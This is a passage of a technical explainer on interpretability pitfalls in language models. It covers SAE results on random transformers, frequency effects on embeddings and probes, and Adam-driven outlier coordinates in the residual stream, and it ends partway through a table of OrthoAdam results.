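Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) face the same problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). Most of the SAEs had 64 times as many latents (dictionary entries) as the residual stream has dimensions and used 32 of them to reconstruct each activation vector.

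They compared five versions of each model. An embedding, in the table, is the vector that the model looks up for each input token.

| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Step 0 | as before training | as before training |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | random | random |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | trained | random |
| Control | new random vector at every occurrence of a token | trained |

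For the re-randomised versions, the researchers drew each weight matrix from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix. These versions therefore keep the scale the weights acquired in training, so only the network at step 0 is truly untrained.

The researchers scored interpretability on a sample of 100 latents from each SAE. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, read passages that strongly activate a latent and wrote an explanation of what the latent responds to. The model then used the explanation to judge whether the latent activates on marked tokens in other passages. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

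On the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. On the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, and the gap narrowed as models grew. This may be why Bricken and colleagues, who used a single-layer transformer, had found a clear difference in 2023. Another group had found one in transformers trained on chess games, where useful concepts may not appear as sparsely as words do in text.

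The reconstruction results were similar. The random versions were generally closer to the trained model than to the control on measures such as explained variance, the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. The re-randomised versions were closer to the trained model than step 0 was, perhaps because they had the same weight scale as the trained model. So the result of an untrained baseline depends partly on how researchers choose the random weights.

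The trained and random versions did differ in how many distinct tokens activated each latent. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token i, counted over the passages that activate it most. With logarithms to base 2, a latent that activates on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that spreads its activation evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models it was usually lower, and the latents did not become more complex in later layers.

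In a re-randomised model, one latent activated on "Christian" in both "Hans Christian Anderson" and "Christian leaders", and another activated on "Stark" in both "Starkville" and "Tony Stark". These latents respond to a string of letters regardless of its meaning. In the trained model, a latent in layer 8 activated on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development, but that model also had latents that activated on a single word.

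### Why random weights give readable latents

Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that the input is already sparse and random weights preserve its structure. Suppose an input vector x is a mixture of a few active features:

x = Dz + ε

Here z lists how active each feature is and is mostly zeros, the columns of D are the features' directions, and ε is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

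Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The directions change from D to WD, but z stays the same, so the output is still a mixture of the same few features. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, but in a toy example the structure survived those too.

Text is very sparse in this sense, because each position holds one token out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The residual stream carries that token's embedding forward, so a given word produces similar activations wherever it occurs, even if the weights are random. The SAE can assign a latent to the word, and a language model can easily explain a latent that activates on a single word.

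The control supports this explanation. It has trained weights but gives a token a different vector each time it occurs, and its interpretability scores drop to chance. A model with random weights and consistent embeddings scores much better. The scores seem to depend more on whether the model can recognise repeated tokens than on whether it has learned anything.

The second explanation is that random networks create sparse structure themselves. When Heap and colleagues passed various inputs through a random two-layer network, SAEs could often reconstruct the outputs with fewer active latents than the inputs required. This happened even when the inputs were pure Gaussian noise. The researchers leave open which explanation matters more in transformers.

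### Random parts in the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and made part of the SAE random instead. An SAE's encoder determines when each latent activates, and its decoder holds the direction that each latent contributes to the reconstruction. If good scores on standard metrics show that an SAE has learned the model's features, an SAE with random directions should score badly.

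The study tested three baselines. In one, the decoder's directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, the encoder's weights stayed fixed at random values, so training could adjust only the decoder and the thresholds at which latents activate. In the "soft-frozen" baseline, training could move the decoder's directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

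The SAEs had 73,728 latents and were trained on activations from Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. Sparse probing measures how well the single most relevant latent can classify text by, for example, sentiment or topic. Causal editing swaps latent values between inputs to change one fact while leaving others alone, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while it still expects Parisians to speak French. These are the scores for one SAE design in layer 12, with about 160 latents active at a time:

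| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents still scored above 0.7.

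Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines match fully trained SAEs is only partly true. Their headline figures use the best baseline for each metric, and no single baseline did well on every metric. In 30 comparisons across two models and three layers, the fully trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance every time, on sparse probing 21 times and on causal editing 20 times.

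The causal-editing scores are also less similar than they look. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The frozen decoder did only slightly better, at 0.554. In layer 19 even the fully trained SAE scored only 0.512, which leaves hardly any room for a baseline to do worse.

The soft-frozen decoder is the most impressive baseline, but it isn't very random. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so one that starts at right angles to a real feature can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the limit leaves plenty of room for learning. However, raising the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the sparse probing score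 only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the causal editing score from 0.728 to 0.681.

The researchers' experiment with artificial data is more convincing. They generated activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and checked how many the SAEs found. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common, while the fourth found 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well without finding the right features, which fits with the finding that SAEs with different seeds learn different features.

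Comparisons with random directions take little compute, and some applied work now includes them. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) uses an SAE to interpret a transformer that models the course of patients' diseases, and its baselines include random directions.

### Separating learned features from inherited ones

Both SAE papers criticize average scores, which count a latent for the word "papers" the same as one for economic development. Neither concludes that SAEs find nothing real in trained models. When Heap and colleagues plotted individual latents, the ones from random models tended to be harder to explain the more tokens they responded to, but some from trained models responded to many different tokens and still had good explanations. An SAE can therefore contain sound features even if its average score is uninformative, but researchers then need evidence for each feature they rely on.

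A more fundamental reply is that random networks carry real information about their input. An SAE that finds a latent for "papers" in a random transformer is not mistaken, because the word is in the input and the activations reflect it. Heap and colleagues accept that the SAE may be faithfully describing the simple computation a random network performs. This reply defends SAEs well, but it doesn't justify the conclusions people draw from them. An SAE could find a latent for the word "lie" in any network that can tell tokens apart, so finding one is no evidence that a model has learned a concept of lying.

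Measures of abstractness might separate the two cases. Entropy alone is too crude, because Heap and colleagues' control had consistently high entropy although its latents were nearly impossible to explain. High entropy together with a good explanation is a better sign, since few latents in the random models had both.

Some causal methods also succeed on random networks, though causal tests might still help because changing a feature that matters to a trained model should change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. In causal abstraction, for example, researchers propose an algorithm and fit a map between its variables and the network's activations. They swap activations between inputs and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports over 80% success on randomly initialised models when the map can be nonlinear, and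 near-perfect maps for a randomly initialised Pythia model on a standard language task. The paper also proves that, under reasonable assumptions, a complex enough map always succeeds.

Allowing only linear maps avoids this problem, but then the method misses anything that a network encodes nonlinearly. More promisingly, the map needed for perfect success became simpler as Pythia trained. Researchers could therefore check whether a map exists for each network and compare how complex it has to be.

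### Learned structure with no function

Comparison with an untrained network can show that training created a structure, but not that the trained network uses it. The class-selective neurons in ResNet-50's early and middle layers would pass this test easily, although the trained network hardly depends on them. A probe that distinguishes facts learned early from facts learned late would also pass, since an untrained network hasn't learned any facts.

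*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the comparison with random weights a low bar and suggests other baselines, such as randomising one block of a trained model or using a partly trained checkpoint. These baselines can narrow down where or when a structure arose, but showing that the structure affects the model's output still requires an intervention such as ablation.

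## How word frequency shapes representations

A few words make up much of any text, and most of the vocabulary is rare. A language model therefore trains on far more examples of some words than others, which affects how it represents them. Some of the resulting structure is useful, because accurate prediction depends on how common each word is. But researchers have also mistaken effects of frequency for information about what words mean.

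### Pulls and pushes

A language model looks up an input embedding for each token it receives. It also has an output embedding for each token in its vocabulary, which it compares with its final activation to score that token as a candidate for the next one. Many models use the same vectors for both, which is called weight tying.

A token's input embedding gets a gradient from its use as input only when the token is in the batch. Its output embedding gets one at every position, because the model scores the whole vocabulary. The gradient step pulls the output embedding towards the current activation if its token comes next and pushes it away otherwise. If "the" makes up 5% of a text and "tendril" one word in a million, then over a billion words of training "the" gets 50 million pulls and "tendril" gets a thousand.

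In *FRAGE*, Gong, He and colleagues (2018) looked for the effect in word2vec, an early method that gives every word one fixed vector. The most frequent 20% of words moved about twice as far during training as the rest, which were counted as rare. All vectors start near the origin, so the rare ones stayed close to it. Nearest neighbours should have related meanings, but those of "Peking" included "quickest", "multicellular" and "epigenetic", while "Beijing" was far away. Over 90% of rare words' neighbours were also rare, but rare words made up 80% of the vocabulary, so the unrelated meanings are better evidence.

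### Vectors in a narrow cone

The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Researchers commonly interpret a high cosine as a sign of similar meaning, and some automatic scores for machine translation are based on that interpretation.

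In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured the average cosine similarity between the activations of randomly chosen words in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. If the vectors pointed in all directions equally, the average would be 0. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. The vectors occupy a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. A cosine of 0.95 between two uses of "dog" would suggest that the model hardly distinguishes them if random words averaged 0, but if random words average 0.99, the two uses are less alike than two unrelated words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts the random-pair average before interpreting a similarity.

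Word frequency contributes to the anisotropy of embeddings. Mu and Viswanath reported in 2018 that word embeddings share a large mean vector and a few dominant directions, which encode frequency rather than meaning. Removing them made the embeddings more useful. Anisotropy persists in newer models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares six recent large models and reports about 60 times more anisotropy in GPT-OSS-120B than in the next most anisotropic model.

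Frequency can also have the opposite effect to the cone, making similar words look unrelated. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) used pairs of sentences containing the same word, where experts had labelled whether the word's meaning was the same in both. They predicted these labels from the cosine similarity of BERT's activations, using the cutoff that best matched the labels on training data. Among the tenth of examples with the most frequent words, people judged 54% to have the same meaning, but the cosine test gave 25%. The effect remained after they controlled for how many dictionary senses a word has, and it also appeared in a second dataset with graded human ratings.

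Frequent words' activations are more spread out than rare words' activations. The researchers took ten uses of each of 39,621 words and found the smallest ball that contained all ten activations. Its radius correlated at 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. They also gave a geometric argument for why a larger ball lowers the cosine, but only in two dimensions. *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting* (2023) argues that this doesn't extend to real embeddings and suggests that the greater length of frequent words' vectors may be the cause instead. Length can't be the whole explanation, because cosine is the dot product divided by the vectors' lengths. Longer vectors lower the cosine only if their dot products don't grow in proportion.

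Similar wording, like word frequency, can be mistaken for meaning. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found that even models trained to measure semantic similarity often place a sentence closer to one with similar wording than to a paraphrase.

### Why the average embedding drifts

One cause of the cone follows from a short calculation, which Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) set out in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*. Let h be the model's final activation and eᵢ the output embedding of token i. The model scores the token by ℓᵢ = eᵢ · h and turns the scores into probabilities:

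pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

If t is the token that actually comes next, the cross-entropy loss is −log pₜ. Its gradient with respect to each embedding is

gᵢ = (pᵢ − δᵢₜ) h

where δᵢₜ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Adding up the gradients over the vocabulary gives

Σᵢ gᵢ = (Σᵢ pᵢ − 1) h = 0

because probabilities sum to 1. SGD moves each embedding by −ηgᵢ, so the moves also sum to zero. Individual embeddings can travel a long way, but their mean stays where it started, near the origin.

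Adam divides each step by √vᵢ, where vᵢ is a running average of the squared gradient. The researchers measured vᵢ to be roughly proportional to the token's frequency, which makes sense because a rare token's gradient is usually tiny except when that token comes next. Rare tokens therefore take larger steps relative to their gradients, and the sum is no longer zero.

Take a vocabulary of three tokens, where A is 100 times and B 25 times as frequent as C. The model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the next token is A. This is a single step, leaving out Adam's averaging over earlier gradients:

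| Token | SGD step | Divide by | Adam step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.3 h | 10 | +0.03 h |
| B | −0.2 h | 5 | −0.04 h |
| C | −0.1 h | 1 | −0.10 h |
| Sum | 0 | | −0.11 h |

The mean embedding moves away from h. A single step doesn't produce a cone, and if h pointed in a completely different direction each time, the steps would largely cancel. The calculation shows that the mean can drift under Adam, but experiments are needed to measure how far it drifts.

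Yu, Song and colleagues had already traced the cone to rare tokens in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021). They trained a small transformer while keeping the embeddings of the rarest 20% of tokens at their starting values. Isotropy, a score that is 1 when the embeddings spread evenly in all directions, rose from 0.293 to 0.739 for the whole vocabulary. The main cause of the cone was the part of the gradient that pushes rare tokens away from activations where a more common token comes next.

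Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk tested Adam's role directly with Coupled Adam, which replaces each token's vᵢ with the average over the vocabulary. Every embedding then has the same effective learning rate, and the steps sum to zero again. The rest of the model still uses ordinary Adam. In the table, "mean shift" is the length of the mean embedding divided by the average length of an embedding. "Word similarity" is the correlation between cosines and human ratings, and "length and frequency" is the correlation between an embedding's length and its token's frequency.

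| Model and training tokens | Optimizer for embeddings | Mean shift | Isotropy | Word similarity | Length and frequency | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M, 20 billion | Adam | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.66 | 3.03 |
| 125M, 20 billion | Coupled Adam | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 2.97 |
| 125M, 20 billion | SGD | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 3.00 |
| 2.6B, 210 billion | Adam | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.54 | −0.52 | 2.131 |
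| 2.6B, 210 billion | Coupled Adam | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 2.129 |

If all embeddings had the same length, a mean shift of 0.82 would give random pairs of tokens an average cosine of 0.82², or about 0.67. With Coupled Adam, the shift nearly disappears in the small model, and cosines improve from an almost useless measure of meaning to a fairly good one. This is strong evidence that Adam's rescaling caused most of the shift in these runs. The rescaling may also produce oversized coordinates in the residual stream.

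The results for the larger model are less dramatic. Its cosines already matched human ratings fairly well with ordinary Adam, and Coupled Adam left a noticeable shift. The researchers suspect weight tying causes this shift, because the gradients from the input side need not sum to zero, but they didn't test this. They trained each large model only once. With a quarter as much data, Coupled Adam slightly raised the 2.6B model's loss, from 2.257 to 2.273.

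The most surprising result in the table is that the choice of optimizer determines the sign of the correlation between embedding length and token frequency. With ordinary Adam, frequent tokens have shorter embeddings, but with SGD or Coupled Adam they have longer ones. A researcher who found that common words have short vectors might mistakenly look for a linguistic reason.

Adam may also explain why frequent tokens don't always move the most. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tracked embeddings across checkpoints after the early phase of training. In Pythia and SmolLM2, frequent tokens stayed closer to their average positions, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance from that average. The pattern was weak or absent in the EuroBERT models, which have a different training objective and a more balanced mix of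 languages. Gong and colleagues had found that frequent words moved farther under SGD, but they measured movement over all of training.

None of this fully explains the cone Ethayarajh found, because it also appeared in hidden-layer activations. Bernas and colleagues cite evidence that self-attention itself may produce anisotropy there, whatever the training objective.

### Facts that appear together often

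Frequency also affects how a model represents facts. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 25 factual relations, such as a country's capital or a person's mother. For each relation, they asked whether a single linear map could stand in for the model's computation:

o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the activation for the subject ("France") in a middle layer, and o is the final activation from which the model predicts the object ("Paris"). W is the matrix of derivatives of o with respect to s, averaged over eight examples.

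They judged the map in two ways. Faithfulness is how often the map gives the same next token as the model. Causality is how often using the map in reverse to edit the subject's activation makes the model give another subject's answer, for example that Miles Davis played the guitar. They relied mostly on causality, because an early checkpoint that repeats the same token for every subject can score well on faithfulness.

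They then counted how often each subject and object had appeared in the same stretch of training text. In the OLMo models, this count correlated with causality at r = 0.82. The subject's frequency alone gave 0.66 and the object's 0.59. Average causality exceeded 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together often enough:

| Model | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
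| GPT-J (6B) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

Relations that reached the threshold early in training already had good linear maps at that point, so the model's overall maturity alone doesn't explain when the maps appear. Three models are too few to establish how the threshold depends on model size.

The quality of the linear maps also helps estimate how often a term appeared in the training data. The researchers trained a regression on OLMo-7B to predict an object's frequency from the quality of the linear maps and the model's accuracy and confidence. When they applied it to GPT-J, 65% of its predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42% for a regression without the linear-map measurements and 31% for always guessing the average. When they trained on GPT-J and tested on OLMo, the corresponding figures were 49%, 41% and 41%. Predictions of how often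 a subject and object appeared together were barely better than guessing the average.

Individual predictions can be far off. The estimate for "Princess Diana" was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry, while the true count was 27,094.

Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show causation, because they didn't train models on altered data. Common relations may also be simpler. A good test would be to vary how often one relation's pairs occur in the training text and see whether the linear map appears at the predicted count.

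### Comparing words of equal frequency

If word frequency strongly affects embeddings, a probe that seems to detect a category of meaning might instead be detecting how common the words in that category are. For example, if technical terms are rarer than everyday words, a probe for rarity will look like a probe for technical vocabulary. Comparing words that are equally common avoids this problem.

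In *Learning to Read Out* (October 2026), He, Shen and colleagues studied how output embeddings develop during training. They used 35 categories, such as nouns for animals, from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by meaning. For each category, they trained a linear probe on two-thirds of Pythia-160M's output embeddings and tested it on the rest. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on tokens inside and outside the category, so guessing scores 0.5. The median across categories rose from 0.499 before training to 0.874 at the end.

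The study has three controls for properties other than meaning:

- A probe that sees only a token's frequency, length in characters, embedding norm and a few surface properties such as capital letters. It predicted some categories well early on, but from step 512 of 143,000 the median probe on the embeddings did better.
- Random sets of tokens that match the category's tokens on these properties.
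- Category labels shuffled among tokens with similar properties.

For the second and third controls, the researchers repeated the procedure 20 times per category and used the 95th percentile of the resulting accuracies as a threshold. By step 1,000, probe accuracy exceeded the threshold in all 35 categories. At the end of training, the median accuracy was 0.272 above the median threshold, which puts that threshold at about 0.60. The probes therefore beat chance by 0.37 but beat this stricter threshold by about 0.27.

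Some of the remainder came from variants of the same word, such as "dog" and "Dog", being split between the training and test sets. Keeping variants in the same set lowered the final median to 0.841. One category, nouns for relations, fell to 0.500, so its apparent success had depended entirely on the variants. 34 categories still exceeded the original thresholds, though the researchers didn't rerun the random controls with this stricter split.

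The matching is imperfect because He and colleagues counted frequency in a separate sample of text instead of Pythia's training data, and relaxed the matching where no similar tokens were available. Matching can also hide real distinctions. Function words such as "of" and "the" are nearly all very common, so a probe for them has few fair comparisons, and a null result wouldn't show that the model fails to distinguish them. For the WordNet categories, though, frequency probably doesn't explain most of the accuracy.

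### Is frequency a confound?

Frequency information in a language model's embeddings could be useful knowledge rather than an artifact of training, because a model that assigned equal probability to "the" and "tendril" would predict text badly.

This is true of the information itself, but not of every form it takes. As He and colleagues point out, adding the same vector u to all output embeddings adds h · u to every score and leaves the probabilities unchanged. If a model has separate input and output embeddings, the drift of its output mean therefore has no effect on its predictions, which makes the drift a training artifact in the strictest sense. The gradients sum to zero for the same reason, since the loss doesn't depend on where the mean is.

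Embeddings can also encode word frequency without forming a cone. With Coupled Adam, embedding length tracks frequency more closely than with ordinary Adam, and the loss is about the same or better in the runs with plenty of data. Yu and colleagues got a similar result by weakening the harmful part of the gradient for rare tokens. Isotropy rose from 0.377 to 0.813, while perplexity, a measure of prediction error, stayed at 15.51 overall and fell from 439 to 75 for rare tokens. Gong and colleagues went further and trained embeddings to make popular words hard for a classifier to distinguish from rare ones, which improved performance on all the tasks they tried.

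However, not all anisotropy is waste. Bernas and colleagues note that a space in which words form clusters can't be perfectly even, and that concentrating on a few directions may help a model generalise. The spread of frequent words in BERT may be useful too. Ethayarajh found that words such as "the" and "of" have some of the most context-dependent activations despite having few meanings, and suggested that this is because they appear in such varied contexts. BERT may need to record those contexts to make its predictions, in which case its activations are fine and the mistake is treating their cosine similarity as a measure of meaning.

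Whether word frequency is a confound therefore depends on the claim being tested. It is the quantity to measure if the claim is that a model represents how common a word is, but it is a confound if the claim is that the model groups animals together, even when learning frequency is useful for the model's task.

Claims about whether a model represents something also need different evidence from claims about how strongly or how linearly it does so. The WordNet probes support the claim that Pythia represents the categories, because the categories remain detectable when word frequency can't reveal them. But a higher score for the animal probe than for the tool probe wouldn't show that Pythia represents animals more strongly, because frequency could still account for the difference. Lampinen and colleagues' toy experiments suggest that more common features take up more of the variance in a model's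 representations.

Merullo and colleagues found that a model can answer questions about a relation accurately even when a linear map captures that relation poorly. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for a star 84% of the time when given five examples, but the linear map's causality was only 44%. The stars and their constellations had appeared together about 21 times on average in the training data. A researcher who looked only for a linear map might conclude that the model knew little about constellations, even though it had learned most of the answers in some other form.

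## Oversized coordinates and the Adam optimizer

Adam rescales the updates to each weight separately, which makes a language model's average embedding drift. The same rescaling may also explain why, in many transformers, a few fixed coordinates of the residual stream hold far larger values than the rest, whatever the input text. Tim Dettmers, who works on running large models at low numerical precision, had found values up to 20 times larger than those in any other coordinate. Elhage and colleagues followed up on his results by asking what these coordinates represent and why the large values sit in single coordinates.

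### Why no coordinate should be special

As with networks M and N, different internal activations can produce identical outputs. Rotating the residual stream changes every coordinate, but the weight matrices that read from it and write to it can compensate. A feature should therefore point in an arbitrary direction, with each of its d coordinates about 1/√d of its length in magnitude, or about 3% for d = 1,000.

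The neurons in a transformer's MLP layers have a privileged basis, meaning that the network treats their axes differently from other directions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains why. The network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, such as one that turns negative values into zero, so rotating the activations before that step would change the output. The residual stream has no such step, apart from small details of normalisation.

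### Two coordinates that BERT depends on

The oversized coordinates first looked important because removing them badly damaged the models. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) studied BERT and similar models, which learn by filling in masked words. Each layer of BERT ends with LayerNorm, which standardises the activation vector, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale and adds a learned bias. In BERT-base, these scales and biases are unusually large at coordinates 308 and 381 of the 768.

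Kovaleva and colleagues set the scale and bias at both coordinates to zero in all 12 layers, which changed 48 of the model's 110 million weights. The loss on masked words rose from 2.30 to 4.53, while disabling two random coordinates raised it only to 2.31. In RoBERTa, a related model, the loss rose from 1.99 to 7.85. GPT-2 was less sensitive, and disabling the coordinate with the largest effect raised its loss from 3.0 to 3.2.

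They also fine-tuned BERT-base on various language tasks, and disabled the two coordinates either after the fine-tuning or before it. These are the changes in score, in points:

| Task | Disabled after fine-tuning | Disabled before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Judging how similar two sentences are | −44.1 | −1.6 |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | −32.3 | −2.9 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | −27.9 | −1.4 |

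The tasks evidently don't require these coordinates. Removing them breaks a model that learned a task with them, but after a short period of training, the model performs almost as well without them.

The positions of the oversized coordinates also look arbitrary. In two published copies of BERT-base, one from Google and one from Hugging Face, the outliers are at different coordinates and have opposite signs.

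### Frequent words and large values

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) found in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* that the values at coordinates 308 and 381 correlate with how often the current token occurs in the training text. The correlation was much higher than for random coordinates, though it varied across layers. With the two coordinates disabled, BERT predicted common tokens too often and rare ones too seldom. Its attention heads also no longer tended to attend to punctuation and the special tokens that mark the ends of sentences, which may be why its performance fell so far.

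To test whether frequency is a cause, Puccetti and colleagues trained three smaller BERT models from the same starting weights. They trained the first on text with a separator token after every sentence and the second on text with about a tenth as many separators. For the third, they replaced many common words with random rare ones. Disabling the worst outlier lowered the first model's score on an inference task by 12.7 points, the second's by 31.8 and the third's by only 2.4.

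Flattening the frequency distribution therefore seems to weaken the outliers, while making one very common token rarer does not. But the third model trained on corrupted text and was about 3 points worse to begin with, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that its outliers may be weak because the whole model is. They also found damaging outliers in an image classifier, which has no vocabulary. Even if frequency explains how large the values are, it doesn't explain why they are in one or two coordinates, because a model could record word frequency along any direction.

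### Measuring alignment with kurtosis

Elhage and colleagues needed a test for whether activations favour the coordinate axes. They used kurtosis, which measures how much a set of numbers is dominated by extreme values. For a single token's activation vector x with d coordinates and mean x̄, it is

κ = (1/d) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)⁴ / [(1/d) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²]²

Numbers drawn from a normal distribution have a kurtosis of 3. If features point in random directions, each feature's contributions to the coordinates look like normally distributed samples. Adding features together preserves this, so the coordinates of the whole vector should have a kurtosis of about 3.

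Suppose a vector has 1,000 coordinates. One is 30, and the others are split roughly evenly between 1 and −1. The mean is close enough to zero to ignore. The average square is (900 + 999)/1,000 ≈ 1.90, and the average fourth power is (810,000 + 999)/1,000 ≈ 811. The kurtosis is 811/1.90² ≈ 225.

A random rotation keeps the vector's length but spreads the 30 over all the coordinates, contributing around 30/√1,000 ≈ 0.95 to each. The coordinates then look like normal samples with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The largest is usually around 5, and the kurtosis is about 3.

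Elhage and colleagues note that a kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that the axes are arbitrary, since features whose activations are normally distributed could also produce it. Kurtosis also doesn't detect a large component that lies between the axes. In the example, the rotated vector still has 47% of its squared length in the direction that used to be a single coordinate. If every token had this component, two otherwise unrelated tokens would have a cosine similarity of about 0.47, before and after the rotation. So the outliers can contribute to the cone of activations that Ethayarajh described, and in BERT they probably do, since Kovaleva and colleagues report that the activations became relatively uniform once they disabled the outliers.

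### Rotating a transformer during training

Elhage and colleagues studied a 200-million-parameter language model whose residual stream has 1,280 coordinates. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 in a large batch of text. A typical layer had 20–60 such coordinates, and kurtosis was far above 3. When they randomly rotated the same activations, kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3.

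Researchers first suspected that LayerNorm caused the outliers, because its separate scale for each coordinate breaks the symmetry slightly. They replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that divides the vector by its root mean square and applies one learned scale to the whole vector. The model performed just as well, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

The trained model also works in rotated coordinates, which is evidence against another possible cause, the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Adding numbers of very different sizes loses digits, so a network might benefit from keeping large features in separate coordinates.

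Precision might still matter during training, so the researchers trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In the "shared rotation" model, every layer applied the same rotation when it read from the residual stream and reversed it when it wrote back. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and write had its own rotation. Both models learned as well as the original.

| Model | Residual stream | Activations as the layers receive them |
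|---|---|---|
| Original | heavy outliers | heavy outliers |
| Shared rotation | kurtosis about 3 | heavy outliers |
| Independent rotations | kurtosis about 3 | slight outliers, mainly in early layers |

In the shared-rotation model, the outliers appeared in the axes in which the layers' weights were stored, and no longer in the residual stream's axes. With independent rotations, no two layers stored their weights in the same axes, and the outliers mostly disappeared. So the layers seem to build up the outliers by all adding to the same coordinates.

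This pattern suggests that the cause acts on stored weights one at a time, as Adam does. But Elhage and colleagues arrived at Adam by ruling out other explanations, and they said that another mechanism might be responsible.

### Swapping the optimizer

Rotating the axes used to describe the weights can change the direction in which Adam moves them, even though the loss stays the same. Suppose that two weights have the gradient (4, 3). SGD moves them along the line through (4, 3). On its first step, Adam divides each component by its own size, which gives (1, 1), a different direction. If we rotate the axes so that the first one lies along the gradient, the gradient becomes (5, 0) and Adam's step is (1, 0). In the original axes, that step is (0.8, 0.6), the same direction as SGD's.

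Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, proves that this happens with any rule that applies a fixed nonlinear function to each gradient entry separately. Singh also trained pairs of transformers that initially differed only by a rotation inside each attention head, which has no effect on the output. The two models in each pair stayed together under plain gradient descent, but under Adam they separated at the first step, by about 10,000 times as much as a pair that differed by a tiny random perturbation.

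Dependence on the axes doesn't automatically produce outliers, so in 2024 researchers compared Adam directly with SGD with momentum, using a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. They reported that excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 during training with Adam but stayed near 0 throughout with SGD, even though they trained the SGD model for about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

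This is good evidence that Adam caused the alignment in that model. But the comparison used only one very small model, and SGD is too slow to repeat it at the scale of a modern one.

### OrthoAdam and the other causes

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) introduced OrthoAdam in *From Attention to Activation*, an optimizer that keeps Adam's speed without its bias toward the stored axes. OrthoAdam rotates each gradient with a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's step in the rotated axes, and rotates the step back.

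They combined it with two changes to the model. The first is the single-scale RMSNorm that Elhage and colleagues had used. The second is Kaul and colleagues' "softmax-1", which allows a head's attention weights to add up to less than 1. In an ordinary transformer the weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to still has to put its weight somewhere, usually on the first token. The table shows some of their results for a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. Lower perplexity means better predictions, and the SGD runs were eight times longer than the others.

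| Optimizer | Attention | Learned scales in normalisation | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | softmax-1 | single | 140 | 26.6 |
| SGD with momentum | softmax-1 | single | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | softmax-1 | single | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | softmax-1 | single | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | ordinary | single | 323 | 27.3 |
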